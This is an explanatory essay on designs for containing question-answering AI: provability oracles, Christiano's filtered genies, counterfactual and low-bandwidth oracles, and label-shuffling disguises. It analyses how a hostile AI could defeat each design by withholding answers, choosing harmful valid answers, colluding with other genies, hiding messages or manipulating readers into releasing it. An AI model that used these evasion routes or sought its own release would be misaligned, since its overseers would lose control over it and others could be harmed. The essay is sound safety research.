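In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) studied how to send messages over a channel, such as a telephone line or radio link, that corrupts part of the signal. Each channel has a capacity, C, in bits per second. He proved that at any rate below C some code makes errors as rare as the user likes, and that above C no code can. His proof showed that such codes exist, but engineers needed about half a century to find practical ones.

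His proof does not exhibit such a code. Suppose a sender transmits for T seconds at a rate R below C. Shannon imagined assigning every possible message to a signal at random. Noise means that the signal someone receives could have come from many different signals, and the receiver can identify the message if only one of those carries a message. When T is long, the chance that a second message is among them is about

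2^(−T(C − R))

If T(C − R) is 20, that is about one in a million. This figure is an average over all random assignments, and at least one assignment must do as well as the average or better. So a good code exists, although nobody has identified one.

Shannon also showed that almost all of these codes are nearly ideal, which is why he called his argument "not a pure existence proof". An engineer could have picked a code at random and almost certainly had a good one, but she could not have used it. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006), a history of the field, identifies decoding as the obstacle. The obvious way to find the best match for a received signal is to compare it with every possible message, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages of 1,000 bits. An answer can therefore be constructive, in that it describes how to get something, without providing anything that works in practice.

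The practical codes of the time were far from the limit. On a standard model of a noisy radio link, with one error allowed per 100,000 bits, Shannon's theory shows that a sender can cut the signal power to about a thirteenth of what an uncoded message needs. Richard Hamming's codes, which Shannon's paper mentions, could at best halve the power. Robert Gallager later invented a much better family of codes, but they were too complex for the technology of the 1960s and 1970s, and other researchers largely forgot them for more than 30 years. After they were rediscovered in the 1990s, an improved version came within 0.04 decibels of the limit in simulation, using less than 1% more power than the theoretical minimum.

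Shannon's theorem was still one of the most useful results of the century. Engineers could use it as a target and stop looking for a better code once they reached it. But someone who needed a near-perfect code in 1950 could do little with the knowledge that one existed, and might not have been able to run Gallager's codes even if an AI had supplied them.

### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky explored how much a bare existence answer would help people trying to survive the arrival of dangerous AI. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a page on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, presents the idea as a dialogue. (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive most of their subject.) Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. After Bob objects, she puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob worries that it could manipulate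 the radio waves, so she runs it inside three layers of simulation. He then worries that it could manipulate the people who read its answers, so she limits it to a few bits, sent at a fixed time.

Alice suggests asking which of two policies would better protect the world from AI. Bob replies that a hostile AI could use even that answer to steer events towards another hostile AI. In her final design, people choose a theorem in advance, the AI tries to prove it from the ZF axioms, and a checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not. Nobody sees the proof, and the operators destroy the machine with thermite.

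Bob accepts that this might be safe but says it is now useless. When Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, he asks how that would save the world. He adds that researchers at MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky worked on AI alignment, rarely know exactly which theorem they need. If they had owned such a box from the start, he says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own would be ahead by perhaps a month. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in *FrontierMath Erdős*, similarly says of his own research that finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Alice could let the AI suggest theorems, but that would give it many ways to influence what people build.

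A one-bit answer also leaves out much of what makes a proof valuable. Mathematicians already assume the Riemann hypothesis to see what would follow from it, so confirming that a proof exists would change little of that work. They hope to learn more from the method of proof. For example, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem brought major progress on a much broader conjecture connecting two areas of mathematics, which other mathematicians proved in full a few years later.

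Bob's challenge is to name a question whose one-bit answer would change what somebody does. Suppose a laboratory could spend $4 million looking for a design worth $10 million, and would have a 60% chance of finding it if it exists. If the laboratory thinks existence is 50% likely, the search has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 4, or −$1 million, so it does not search. After a reliable "yes", the search has an expected value of $2 million. The laboratory has an even chance of hearing "yes", so the answer is worth $1 million to it before it asks. If it already thought existence 95% likely, it would search anyway, and the answer would be worth only $200,000, from the 5% chance of saving the $4 million search.

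The best candidates are questions about things that people already have. Suppose engineers have written the control software for a chemical plant and want to know whether any sequence of inputs could open two particular valves at once. They can ask the AI whether a proof exists that this cannot happen, and a one-bit answer is enough because they already have the program. If the answer is 1, they can run the program with more confidence, provided they stated the property correctly. A 0 is much less informative, because the program may be faulty, or it may be safe but the AI couldn't find a proof or withheld one.

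"Useless" is also too strong for a box that is as safe as Bob allows. If asking a question had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people, it would be worth asking if it saved more than about eight lives on average. Adding the allowance for mistakes in the safety argument that Ord and his colleagues used in their example would raise the risk to about one in a million and the threshold to about 8,000 lives. Some medical questions might meet even that threshold. Bob could still raise FAWS's objection about the next laboratory, but that objection is weak when a question carries so little risk.

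### The NP genie

A more generous design lets the AI show its evidence. Scott Aaronson, in *The NP genie* (2018), a post on the computer scientist's blog, imagined a genie that can answer a question only by pointing to evidence that any competent person could then examine without trusting the genie. The name comes from NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, although Aaronson used the idea loosely. He limited each answer to 1,000 characters of plain English and proposed six questions:

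- Which physics beyond current theory could experiments confirm with the technology of 2018, and what are the experiments?
- Where is the Ark of the Covenant, or what remains of it?
- What is a sketch of a solution to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve?
- Where should astronomers point radio telescopes to find irrefutable evidence of alien life?
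- What happened to Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, and where is the wreckage?
- Where could someone find intact DNA from dinosaurs other than birds?

All of these ask for the answer itself, not only whether one exists. The provability oracle would at most report that a sketch of the P versus NP proof exists, while the genie would supply the sketch, and mathematicians could try to fill in the details. Aaronson would not have used a question on the Riemann hypothesis because he was already confident enough that it is true.

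His readers struggled to follow the rule about evidence, and he complained that one after another had treated the genie as a source of answers to any question. Those who followed the rule found limits to what such a genie could offer. Lou Scheffer argued that it might save science only about 50 years, because checking a discovery takes much of the technology that people needed to make it. In 1900 the genie could have described the double helix of DNA, which researchers found in 1953, but nobody could have confirmed the structure without X-ray crystallography, which began in 1912. He thought the genie would be most valuable for problems that have an enormous search space but need only simple tools, such as where to dig for an ancient manuscript. In terms of the factors of u, the AI has a large advantage in finding answers to such questions, and people can still check them.

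Another reader, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, pointed out that a plan people expect to solve climate change may not solve it. If readers' approval is the only test, a genie can pass by being convincing. He suspected that an adversarial version would be far more likely to lead to dystopia than utopia. Other questions are dangerous even though their answers can be checked perfectly. One reader asked for the passwords to a list of email accounts, which anyone could verify by logging in.

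Readers also disagreed about what the genie's silence would reveal. One wrote that a "no" was unhelpful because it came without evidence. Aaronson replied that it would still show that no evidence existed, which people might never learn otherwise. That holds for his genie, which always gives the evidence if there is any. Scheffer added that the genie may also stay silent because the person asking could not understand the evidence. Archimedes, for example, could not have followed the modern proof that squaring the circle is impossible.

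### Building an answer from yes-or-no questions

Aaronson noted that his genie would be about as useful if it only said "hotter" or "colder" while people searched. A commenter on Arbital similarly noted that someone who can ask the provability oracle whether a solution exists can also ask whether one exists that starts with a 1. Computer scientists call this a *search-to-decision reduction*, because it turns finding an answer into a series of yes-or-no decisions.

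In *Lecture Notes 4*, Bun (2023) demonstrates the method on logical formulas. Each variable in a formula can be 1 (true) or 0 (false), and the formula is *satisfiable* if some choice of values makes it true. The questioner first asks whether the formula is satisfiable, then takes the variables in order, setting each to 0 and asking whether the formula can still be true. The questioner keeps the 0 if the answer is yes and changes it to 1 if the answer is no. A formula with n variables takes n + 1 questions.

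Consider the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

| Question | Answer | What the group learns |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formula satisfiable? | Yes | A solution exists |
| Is it satisfiable with x₁ = 0? | Yes | x₁ = 0 |
| With x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0? | No | x₂ = 1 |
| With x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0? | Yes | x₃ = 0 |

Four one-bit answers have produced the solution 010. The values 101 also satisfy the formula, but the procedure tries 0 first, so if the AI answers truthfully, the result is always 010 and the AI cannot influence which solution comes out. If it falsely answers "no" to the second question, however, the group sets x₁ to 1 and ends up with 101. That solution passes every check, so the group cannot detect the lie from the result.

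The same method works for any answer that a computer can check quickly, but the group has to ask about partial answers. A quick test can show that a large number is composite (the product of smaller numbers) without revealing its factors, so asking whether the number is composite doesn't help someone who wants to find them. Asking whether it has a factor below a million does help, because the group can keep narrowing the range until only one number is left. In *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser treat it as a basic question whether finding a solution to a problem in NP always reduces to deciding whether one exists. It does for satisfiability and the other NP-complete problems, which are the hardest in NP.

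Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* applies the method to an AI that its owners don't trust. The AI gives its proof to an automatic filter, which reports only whether the proof passed. The AI can't fake a "yes", since only a valid proof passes. The owners first ask for a proof of length 1, then length 2 and so on until one passes, and then find its bits one by one. This takes about two questions per bit, so a 100-bit answer takes about 200 questions, whereas trying every possibility would take about 10³⁰ attempts. Long answers are still slow, because the filter reports after exactly ten minutes so that the AI can't send a message through its timing. A proof of ten million bits would take about 380 years if the owners asked one question at a time.

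### When a proof contains a program

A group that wants a program might ask for a proof that a suitable one exists, but not every proof provides a way to find the program. A classic argument shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If the square root of 2 raised to the power of the square root of 2 is rational, it is the example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power of the square root of 2 again gives 2, which is rational. The argument doesn't establish which case holds, so a reader who wants the example still has to choose between two candidates.

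A *constructive* proof can't use this move. A constructive proof that one of two statements is true must show which one, and a constructive proof that something exists must show how to find it. Suppose we have a constructive proof that for every list of numbers there is a list of the same numbers in increasing order. The proof must show how to get the ordered list from the original, so a computer can run it as a sorting program. More generally, a constructive proof that for every input x there is a correct output y yields a program that computes such a y from x.

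The program may be far too slow to use. If a computer can check whether y is correct, then any proof that a correct y always exists, constructive or not, guarantees that trying every possible y will eventually find one. But this search may take longer than the age of the universe. A group that needs a fast program has to include a time limit in the statement it wants proved.

The same statement can also have different constructive proofs that yield different programs. One proof of the statement about lists might yield a program that repeatedly swaps neighbouring numbers, and another might yield one that splits the list in half and sorts each part. Both programs are correct, but the AI chooses between them when it chooses which proof to supply. A statement that some program meets a requirement may have millions of proofs, each containing a different program.

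### More construction means more choice

Requiring a constructive answer thus conflicts with safety, because an n-bit answer can be any of 2ⁿ messages. Even if English offered just two options per character, Aaronson's 1,000 characters would allow about 10³⁰¹ different answers. But a long answer doesn't always give an AI more choice. If only one million-digit solution passes, the AI can choose only whether to give it.

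A group can sometimes cut the number of acceptable answers to one by adding random requirements. In 1986 the computer scientists Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed how to do this for logical formulas. For each requirement, the group picks some of the variables by coin flips and sets whether their sum must be even or odd. About half of all possible answers satisfy each requirement. If N answers are acceptable at first, about N/2ᵏ remain after k requirements, so roughly one is left when 2ᵏ is close to N.

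The small formula above has two solutions, 010 and 101. If the coins pick only x₃ and the sum must be even, x₃ must be 0, so only 010 is left. If they pick all three variables and the sum must be even, only 101 is left. If they pick x₁ and x₂, the sum is odd for both solutions, so requiring an odd sum keeps both and requiring an even sum removes both. One random requirement has a 50% chance of leaving exactly one solution, a 25% chance of leaving both and a 25% chance of leaving neither. The requirement is chosen at random, so the AI has no influence over which solution survives.

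Christiano used this idea to shorten his procedure to an estimated 80 or so questions for a proof of length a trillion. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so the group can find the proof's length in about 40 questions by halving the range each time. It needs about 40 more to find, in the same way, how many random requirements it can add before no proof is left. Then the filter releases the whole proof, which should be the only one the AI could find that meets every requirement. At ten minutes each, 80 questions take about 13 hours, while the bit-by-bit method would take 38 million years. Christiano later withdrew the scheme because it relies on the AI never giving a false "no". If the AI falsely says it can't find a proof that meets five requirements, for example, the group will stop at four, when a sixteenth of the acceptable proofs are still available.

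A group could avoid relying on honest answers if the AI had to prove that its answer was the right one to give. *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) studies conversations in which a checker ends up with one particular solution or rejects, whatever the other party says. An honest party must be able to lead the checker to that solution with a probability of at least two thirds, and a dishonest one must have at most a one-third chance of making it accept any other. The paper achieves this for the problem of matching up two networks that differ only in their labels. Many matchings may work, but the other party has to prove that its own comes first in a fixed order, using a series of proofs like the one about shuffled networks.

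Goldwasser and colleagues also found that the method is unlikely to work for NP-complete problems if the conversation has a fixed number of rounds, since success would overturn a widely held belief about which problems are hard. It can work if the number of rounds grows with the size of the problem, but the AI may then need much more computing power than it took to find a solution. Christiano doubted that even a very capable AI could prove that it had found the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis. To do so, it would have to show that no shorter proof exists.

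Random requirements can still help a group that knows roughly how many answers are acceptable, because it can decide how many requirements to impose before it asks. In the earlier drug example, a hostile AI without such requirements would always choose one of the ten fatal molecules among the million that pass every test. With 20 random requirements on how a molecule is written in code, about one of the million will be left on average. Each fatal molecule has a one in 2²⁰ chance of meeting all 20, so the chance that any of the ten is available is about one in 100,000, the same as the risk from an AI that picks at random.

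This protection doesn't help when the typical answer to a request is harmful. Christiano gave the example of a world where nearly every cure for cancer would also wipe out humanity. The AI can also weaken the protection by refusing to answer. Often no molecule will meet the random requirements, so the group can't tell a refusal from an honest failure and will want to draw new requirements. Each draw gives a hostile AI another chance that one of the ten harmful molecules will qualify. If the AI stays silent until one does, and the group is willing to draw 100 times, the risk rises to about one in 1,000.

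## Restricting which answer the AI can choose

A hostile AI that waits out a group's random requirements loses nothing by staying silent. Christiano's December 2010 proposal, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, tried to make the AI lose a great deal by staying silent. Other designs change what earns the AI a reward, cut the list of possible answers, or hide what the question is about. All of these designs aim to lower d, the probability of catastrophe, but they also limit what the group can usefully ask.

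### Christiano's genie

Christiano imagined a genie more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined, which hates its owner and wants to destroy civilisation. It is trapped in a bottle, and everything it says passes through a filter the owner controls. The genie can refuse to help, so the owner needs something to bargain with. The owner can either destroy the genie or release it into another world, from which it can never affect this one. Christiano assumed that the genie wants to be released rather than destroyed more than it wants anything else, including the end of humanity. The owner can summon as many genies as the task requires.

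The owner asks only for things that a program can check, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or a physical theory that accounts for a body of unexplained data. Christiano first considered a filter that lets any valid solution through. He rejected it because a valid proof could also contain a coded threat, and a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could also be a destructive AI. In his second version, the filter withholds the solution and reports only whether the genie supplied a valid one. The owner releases the genie if it did and destroys it otherwise. A new genie then gets the next question, and the owner assembles a solution from the yes-or-no reports.

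His argument that this would work is short. Since the filter rules out a false "yes", the only way to lie is to withhold a solution and cause a false "no", and the owner destroys any genie that does this. A genie that cares most about its own release will therefore supply a solution whenever it can find one. A genie that can't find one has no influence, since nothing it sends will change the report. (The owner destroys that genie too, having no way to tell failure from refusal.)

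Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, asked what the scheme added, since an owner with honest genies could ask in plain English for the shortest proof. Christiano replied that the owner would have to recognise lies in plain English to punish them, whereas the scheme only requires punishing every "no". Another commenter, jimrandomh, pointed out that false answers were never the main worry, because the filter rejects them anyway. The scheme is meant to stop the genie from choosing among correct answers.

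Christiano thought a real AI could serve as the genie if its only aim was for someone to press a reward button before anyone pressed a punishment button. He expected this aim to be far easier to build into an AI than human values. He wrote that the result would be "extraordinarily good at solving problems but completely incapable of doing any damage".

### Genies that reason alike

Yudkowsky objected that the genies might cooperate without communicating. He had developed timeless decision theory, in which an agent takes into account that others who reason the same way will reach the same decision. Genies that reasoned this way could each work out what the others would do and settle on a common plan.

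The four-question search from the previous section illustrates such a plan. The formula had two solutions, 010 and 101. Honest genies answer yes, yes, no, yes, which gives 010, and the owner destroys only the third genie, which faced an impossible request. Suppose the genies would gain something if the owner got 101 instead. The second genie then has to withhold a solution, so the answers become yes, no, yes, no. The owner gets 101 and destroys two genies instead of one.

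Christiano replied that the second genie would give up what it wants most, and the others could not repay it. jimrandomh agreed that the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Here the genie that makes the sacrifice ends up worse off.

About two years later, Wei Dai raised a harder version, in which a genie might commit to the plan before it knows whether it will be one of the losers. In the example, until a genie knows which question it will face, its chance of destruction is 25% if all the genies are honest and 50% if they aim for 101. It gains by committing to the plan if it values the release of 101 at more than a quarter of the difference between its own release and its destruction. If the commitment is binding, the genie goes through with the plan even when it turns out to be second. In that case, Christiano's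 argument holds only if the genie would refuse any extra risk of destruction, whatever it stood to gain.

That makes the genie's exact goal crucial, and several commenters doubted that anyone could choose it. nshepperd described genies that want paperclips, staples, buckets and spoons, and that work together to release an AI that will make some of each. Christiano conceded that his scheme would be insecure against such genies. He needed genies that prefer their owner's generosity now to world domination later, such as one that only wants to produce its first paperclip as soon as possible. jimrandomh had defended the proposal's logic but thought its assumptions unlikely to hold, since a genie that took over the universe might find a way to undo its punishment. Another commenter pointed out that a self-improving AI has to preserve its goal through every change, and that this might be the hardest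 part of building a safe AI. Christiano thought a goal as simple as the button would be much easier to preserve than a complex one.

He later added two notes to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*. In one, he accepted that the argument required proving a statement such as "a rational agent will do X", which nobody knew how to do. For example, an AI that wants its reward button pressed might not press it, because it fears that it is in a simulation and that the real button will be pressed only if the simulated AI holds back. In the other, he wrote that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

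Christiano's retraction is about the genies' motives. Removing their choice is still a sensible goal, and he was clear about how much it could achieve. In the earlier drug example, where ten molecules in a million were fatal, a hostile AI that could choose would certainly supply a fatal one, but if nobody chose, the risk would be only one in 100,000. If nine out of ten cures for a disease were fatal, however, a cure the AI had no part in choosing would still kill nine times out of ten. Removing the AI's choice also lowers u, the chance of a useful answer, because the owner can ask only for things that an automatic checker can recognise.

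### Forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle can exploit its freedom to choose between answers even if it isn't hostile. If it is rewarded for accuracy and people act on its forecasts, it can earn that reward by choosing forecasts that lead people to make them come true.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to find such incentives from a diagram. Points represent the important features of a situation, and arrows show which features affect which others. The paper proves that an AI making a single decision can gain from controlling a feature only if a path of arrows leads from that feature to the AI's reward, after removing arrows for information the AI has no use for. An oracle rewarded for accuracy has such a path, because its reward depends on the event it forecasts. If people also read the forecast and respond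 to it, another arrow runs from the forecast to the event, and the oracle has both a reason to influence the event and a means of doing so.

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small example with 26 fictional companies. Suppose one of them will make a profit of 6 if nobody hears a forecast. Once people hear a forecast, the company's profit is 70% of 6 plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicted. A forecast of 6 then leads to a profit of 7.8, so it is wrong. A forecast x comes true only if

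x = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x

which gives x = 10.5. An oracle that earns its reward by matching the published result should therefore announce 10.5. It will be exactly right, although the company would have made only 6 without it.

This example has one self-fulfilling forecast, but some questions have several. Suppose a forecast of a bank run would cause one, and a forecast of calm would prevent it. Either forecast would be perfectly accurate, so a reward for accuracy gives the oracle no reason to prefer one over the other. The choice then depends on whatever else the oracle cares about, and the group can't detect a bad choice by checking whether the forecast came true.

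### Rewarding only unread answers

The *counterfactual oracle* of Armstrong and O'Rourke removes the arrow from the forecast to the event, at least in every case where the oracle can earn anything. After the oracle answers, a random event with a small probability decides whether to erase the answer. If the event happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

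R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 if people read it, F is the true value, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning one that gives the highest expected score to an honest report of the expected value. A common choice is −(F − o)². If the oracle thinks that 4 and 8 are equally likely, for example, answering 6 has an expected penalty of 4, while answering 8 has an expected penalty of 8.

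Suppose the group asks about the company that would make 6 if no forecast influenced anybody, and the answer has a 1% chance of being erased. An answer of 6 carries no penalty. An answer of 10.5 would be off by 4.5 in the erased case, for a penalty of 20.25, or about 0.2 on average. A message written to persuade readers to release the oracle gets no reward when people read it and scores badly when it is erased. The best answer is therefore 6, and the group gets to read it 99% of the time.

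Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network in this way. Its error on erased answers fell to zero, but its error on the answers people read did not, because publishing a forecast of 6 still raises the profit to 7.8. The group learns what would have happened if it had never seen the answer, and it has to work out for itself how seeing the answer changes the outcome.

The design lowers d by making manipulation worthless to an oracle that cares only about this reward. The group loses any answer that is erased, so a 1% chance of erasure reduces u by a hundredth. A chance this low also slows learning, since the oracle gets feedback only on erased answers, and the group has to ask about 100,000 questions to give it feedback on 1,000 of them.

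A low chance of erasure also means that a small flaw in the oracle's goal can lead it to manipulate. Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1 to the oracle when the answer is erased, a manipulative one is worth 0, and training has accidentally made escape worth 0.02. With a 1% chance of erasure, a perfect answer is worth 0.01 on average. A manipulative answer is worth 0.99 × 0.02 times its chance of success, so the oracle does better by manipulating if that chance is just over half. If the group raises the chance of erasure to 10%, a perfect answer is worth 0.1 and a manipulative one at most 0.018. The group then loses a tenth of its answers but can tolerate a much larger flaw in the oracle's goal.

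Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that the oracle be unable to manipulate the automatic scoring system and that it care only about the current question. They also say that if an answer is erased, the group must not ask a second oracle the same question. Otherwise, the first oracle would predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer, and self-fulfilling forecasts could return.

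The counterfactual oracle is also useless for questions whose answers nobody would learn if the oracle's own answer were erased. If the group asks whether a drug will work, it must be willing to test the drug whenever the answer is erased. If the worry is a side effect that takes ten years to appear, the scoring system has to wait ten years. More seriously, as an entrant in Armstrong's *Contest* noticed, the oracle can't forecast a disaster that would destroy it or its scoring system, because it would never receive a reward for that forecast. A group that used it to look for dangers could mistake the lack of a warning for evidence of safety.

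### Choosing from a short list

The other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, has to pick its answer from a list that people have made or approved. The oracle may still want to escape, but Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the list excludes every answer that would lead to the oracle's release. At the extreme, the list contains only "yes" and "no". A group that wants more general answers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter answers, though nobody knows how to estimate that length with confidence.

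The oracle's reward depends on what happens after people read its choice. If the question is which share will do best over the next week, the reward can be

R(o) = (n − r) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of companies on the list and r is the final rank of the one the oracle picked. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

Most questions don't come with a ranking like this. Suppose the research group has 32 candidate drugs and can afford to test two. It can use a method that Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest for funding research projects. The group tests the oracle's choice and another candidate picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice does. If four of the 32 drugs work, a random pick succeeds one time in eight, while an oracle that could identify the working drugs would succeed every time.

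The list also limits the harm. If one candidate in 100,000 has a fatal delayed effect, the chance that a list of 32 includes one is about 0.03%. Even an AI that is certain to be hostile can't choose a fatal drug that isn't on the list, whereas it would supply one every time if it designed the drug itself. The restriction also lowers u, because the oracle can't provide a drug that nobody has thought of, so the list must already contain a useful answer. A low-bandwidth oracle is therefore most useful when people have plenty of ideas and no good way to choose among them.

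People always read this oracle's answer, so self-fulfilling answers remain possible. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning the best answer on the list would be the same if the oracle had said nothing. The drug question roughly meets this condition because naming a drug does not change its chemistry, although doctors who know which drug the oracle picked may rate it more favorably. The share question can fail the condition badly, since an obscure company may top the ranking only because the oracle named it.

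Several safe short answers can also combine into a dangerous long one. Suppose the group is confident that any five-bit message is safe, but its question has 1,024 possible answers, which take ten bits to express. It could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. Each half would be harmless alone, but together they could form a dangerous message that leads to the release of both oracles. The group avoids this if it can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut that oracle down before asking the second. Each oracle must also care only about its next reward, because one that planned ahead could spread a dangerous message over many individually safe answers.

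### Questions from the 2019 contest

The prizes in Armstrong's *Contest* show where he thought each design was strongest. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that Wei Dai won $350 for his ideas on having the counterfactual oracle predict human work. One such entry asks the oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on a research forum over some future period if nobody saw its answer. If the answer is erased, researchers write their posts as usual, and a program rewards the oracle according to how closely its predictions match the most popular ones. If the answer isn't erased, researchers can read a year's worth of predicted posts in an afternoon.

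Such answers should be about as safe as the forum itself, which keeps d low. They also limit u, because the oracle can only report what people would have produced in the time allowed. The entrant admitted that the oracle might write text designed to fool the program that measures similarity. A commenter asked what would happen if some other AI would have written the posts to manipulate readers.

A user called cousin_it won $150, the largest of the smaller awards, for arguing that this last worry reflects a general flaw. One entry proposed that people promise to write a message to their past selves in a week's time, and that the oracle predict the message. If a hostile AI appears during that week in the world where nobody reads the prediction, it can write the message itself, and the oracle will deliver it. People might also try to see further ahead by having each message include a prediction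 of the next. If a hostile AI has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing each week, a one-week forecast carries little risk, but a chain that reaches 1,000 weeks ahead has almost a 10% chance of passing through a world where a hostile AI has taken over the messages.

A partial remedy from the discussion is that, after an erasure, users of an oracle that looks N days ahead should stop using such oracles for N days. Insurance could cover their losses from the pause. This breaks the chain but doesn't remove the danger within a single forecast. The danger also depends on whether the hostile AI would spend effort in its own world to gain power in another one.

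Wei Dai and William_S shared the $350 for the low-bandwidth oracle. Wei Dai proposed having the oracle predict where investigators would find evidence of the most serious crime in progress. The answer is a position on Earth and a type of place to look, such as a basement or a browser history. Investigators search there, look further if they find enough evidence, and reward the oracle according to how serious the crime was. If each position covers 100 square metres, the Earth's surface has about five trillion of them, so an answer carries roughly 42 bits even before it names a type of place. An oracle with an aim of its own could do a lot to further it by choosing whose home the police search.

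William_S proposed using the oracle to criticise plans for building a safe AI. People list lines of thought that might reveal a problem, and the oracle picks one. They then spend equal time on that line and on another chosen at random, and reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful. A hostile oracle can waste their time or steer them away from a fatal flaw, but it can't introduce an idea of its own. Here too, u depends on whether someone has put the right line of thought on the list.

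An entry that did not win shows how hard it is to fix one problem without worsening another. The oracle ranks a million possible experiments by how much people would learn from each. A program picks three at random, and people carry them out without knowing how the oracle ranked them, so the ranking can't influence the judges. The oracle gets its reward only if it ranked those three in the same order as the judges. The program then reveals the oracle's top ten in random order and deletes the rest of the ranking. This deals well with self-fulfilling answers, but choosing ten experiments from a million lets the oracle convey nearly 180 bits of information.

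Evhub, another user, won $50 for an idea that would let the counterfactual oracle handle harder questions. In the erased case, a person answers the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the oracle's reward depends on how well it predicted the person's answer. This creates a risk because the person reads the oracle's answers to the smaller questions. A commenter pointed out that the oracle could answer every question with a persuasive argument for repeating that argument. If the argument worked, each person would repeat it, and the oracle would have predicted their answers perfectly.

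Armstrong and O'Rourke show that an oracle with the right goal would gain nothing from manipulation. One participant in the same discussion objected to both designs because developers get whatever system their training selects, and that system can score well in training without having the intended goal. Evhub accepted that his proposal didn't guarantee the intended goal, and thought that most systems with goals of their own would have goals that extend beyond the erased cases. If that is right, the reward rule lowers d only to the extent that training makes the oracle pursue the reward.

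### Disguising the problem

A group could instead try to make the AI's choice of answer useless to it, whatever its goals. *Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, an online essay, also starts from how much choice the AI has. A request for the prime factors of a number leaves it none, because there is only one right answer and anyone can check it by multiplying. The essay finds no problem of this kind general enough to stand in for all the others, so it proposes letting the AI choose but hiding from it what the choice means.

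The method translates a question into a puzzle about two networks. Suppose a laboratory must store its chemicals in three rooms and keep any two that react with each other in different rooms. In the first network, each chemical is a point, and a line joins each pair that reacts. In the second, each room is a point, and a line joins every pair. A safe storage plan is a mapping from the first network to the second that sends joined points to joined points. The laboratory shuffles the labels on both networks at random, gives the AI only the shuffled versions and asks for a mapping. The laboratory then reverses the shuffling to recover a plan.

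The shuffling stops a hostile AI from deliberately putting the most dangerous group of chemicals in the room beside the air intake. The AI can still divide the chemicals into three groups, but it can't tell which room is which, so its answer is equally likely to turn into any of the six possible assignments of groups to rooms.

The essay makes a technical slip by formally defining the puzzle as finding an exact one-to-one match between two networks. Nobody has shown that this version can express every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The looser mapping in the storage example, where many chemicals may go to the same room, can express them all, and the shuffling works equally well for it.

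Shuffling the labels of a network does not hide its shape. A chemical that reacts with 17 others still has 17 lines under any labelling, so an AI that knows some chemistry might recognise it. The essay describes an extreme case in which many of the questions include the whole of Wikipedia. The AI may notice the same pattern in each, decode it and find an article about itself that describes a common test problem. It could then wait for that problem, work out how the labels have moved and give a solution that starts a nuclear war once someone reverses the shuffling. The author does not know how likely this is. A commenter thought it was the main weakness, because questions worth asking tend to be full of details about the world.

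Another commenter objected that the scheme tries to stop an AI from doing harm, when a well-built AI wouldn't try to do harm. The commenter also doubted that anyone could build a safe, very capable problem solver without solving alignment first. This is a fair complaint about the essay's title, but even an imperfect disguise makes a harmful choice harder. Unlike Christiano's scheme, the disguise also doesn't require the AI to value its reward above everything else.

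If the disguise works, d falls to the share of solutions that are harmful, which is also the best the genie could have achieved. The method reduces u considerably, because the group has to express its question as a precise puzzle, and nobody knows how to do that for most requests in ordinary language. The author also expects the method to be much less efficient than simply asking, and therefore impractical while developers are racing each other.

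### An AI with no aims

The designs above try to control an AI that may have goals of its own. Other researchers have tried to describe a system that answers questions without having any goals. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) has a machine learning system build a model of a world that deliberately differs from the real one. An agent works out the best action in that world and then takes it in the real one. Holtman uses this method mainly for agents, such as one with an emergency stop button, but also to construct a counterfactual oracle that is not an agent.

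*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, makes a broader proposal. It describes a "Scientist AI" that is meant to explain the world without acting in it or trying to please anyone. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts are meant to account for uncertainty.

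Suppose the research group asks such a system whether a drug is safe. It might give 90% weight to a theory that puts the chance of a fatal delayed effect at 0.1%, and 10% weight to one that puts it at 20%. The combined answer is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2%, whereas a system that reported only the theory it gave the most weight would answer 0.1%.

If the system has no aims, it won't search for the one fatal molecule that passes every test, so the part of d that comes from hostile choice disappears. The danger from true but destructive knowledge remains. A forecast can also change what it describes, so the group has to specify whether its question assumes that people will read the answer. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument also applies, so the builders would need to show that the way the system selects what to compute does not amount to pursuing a goal.

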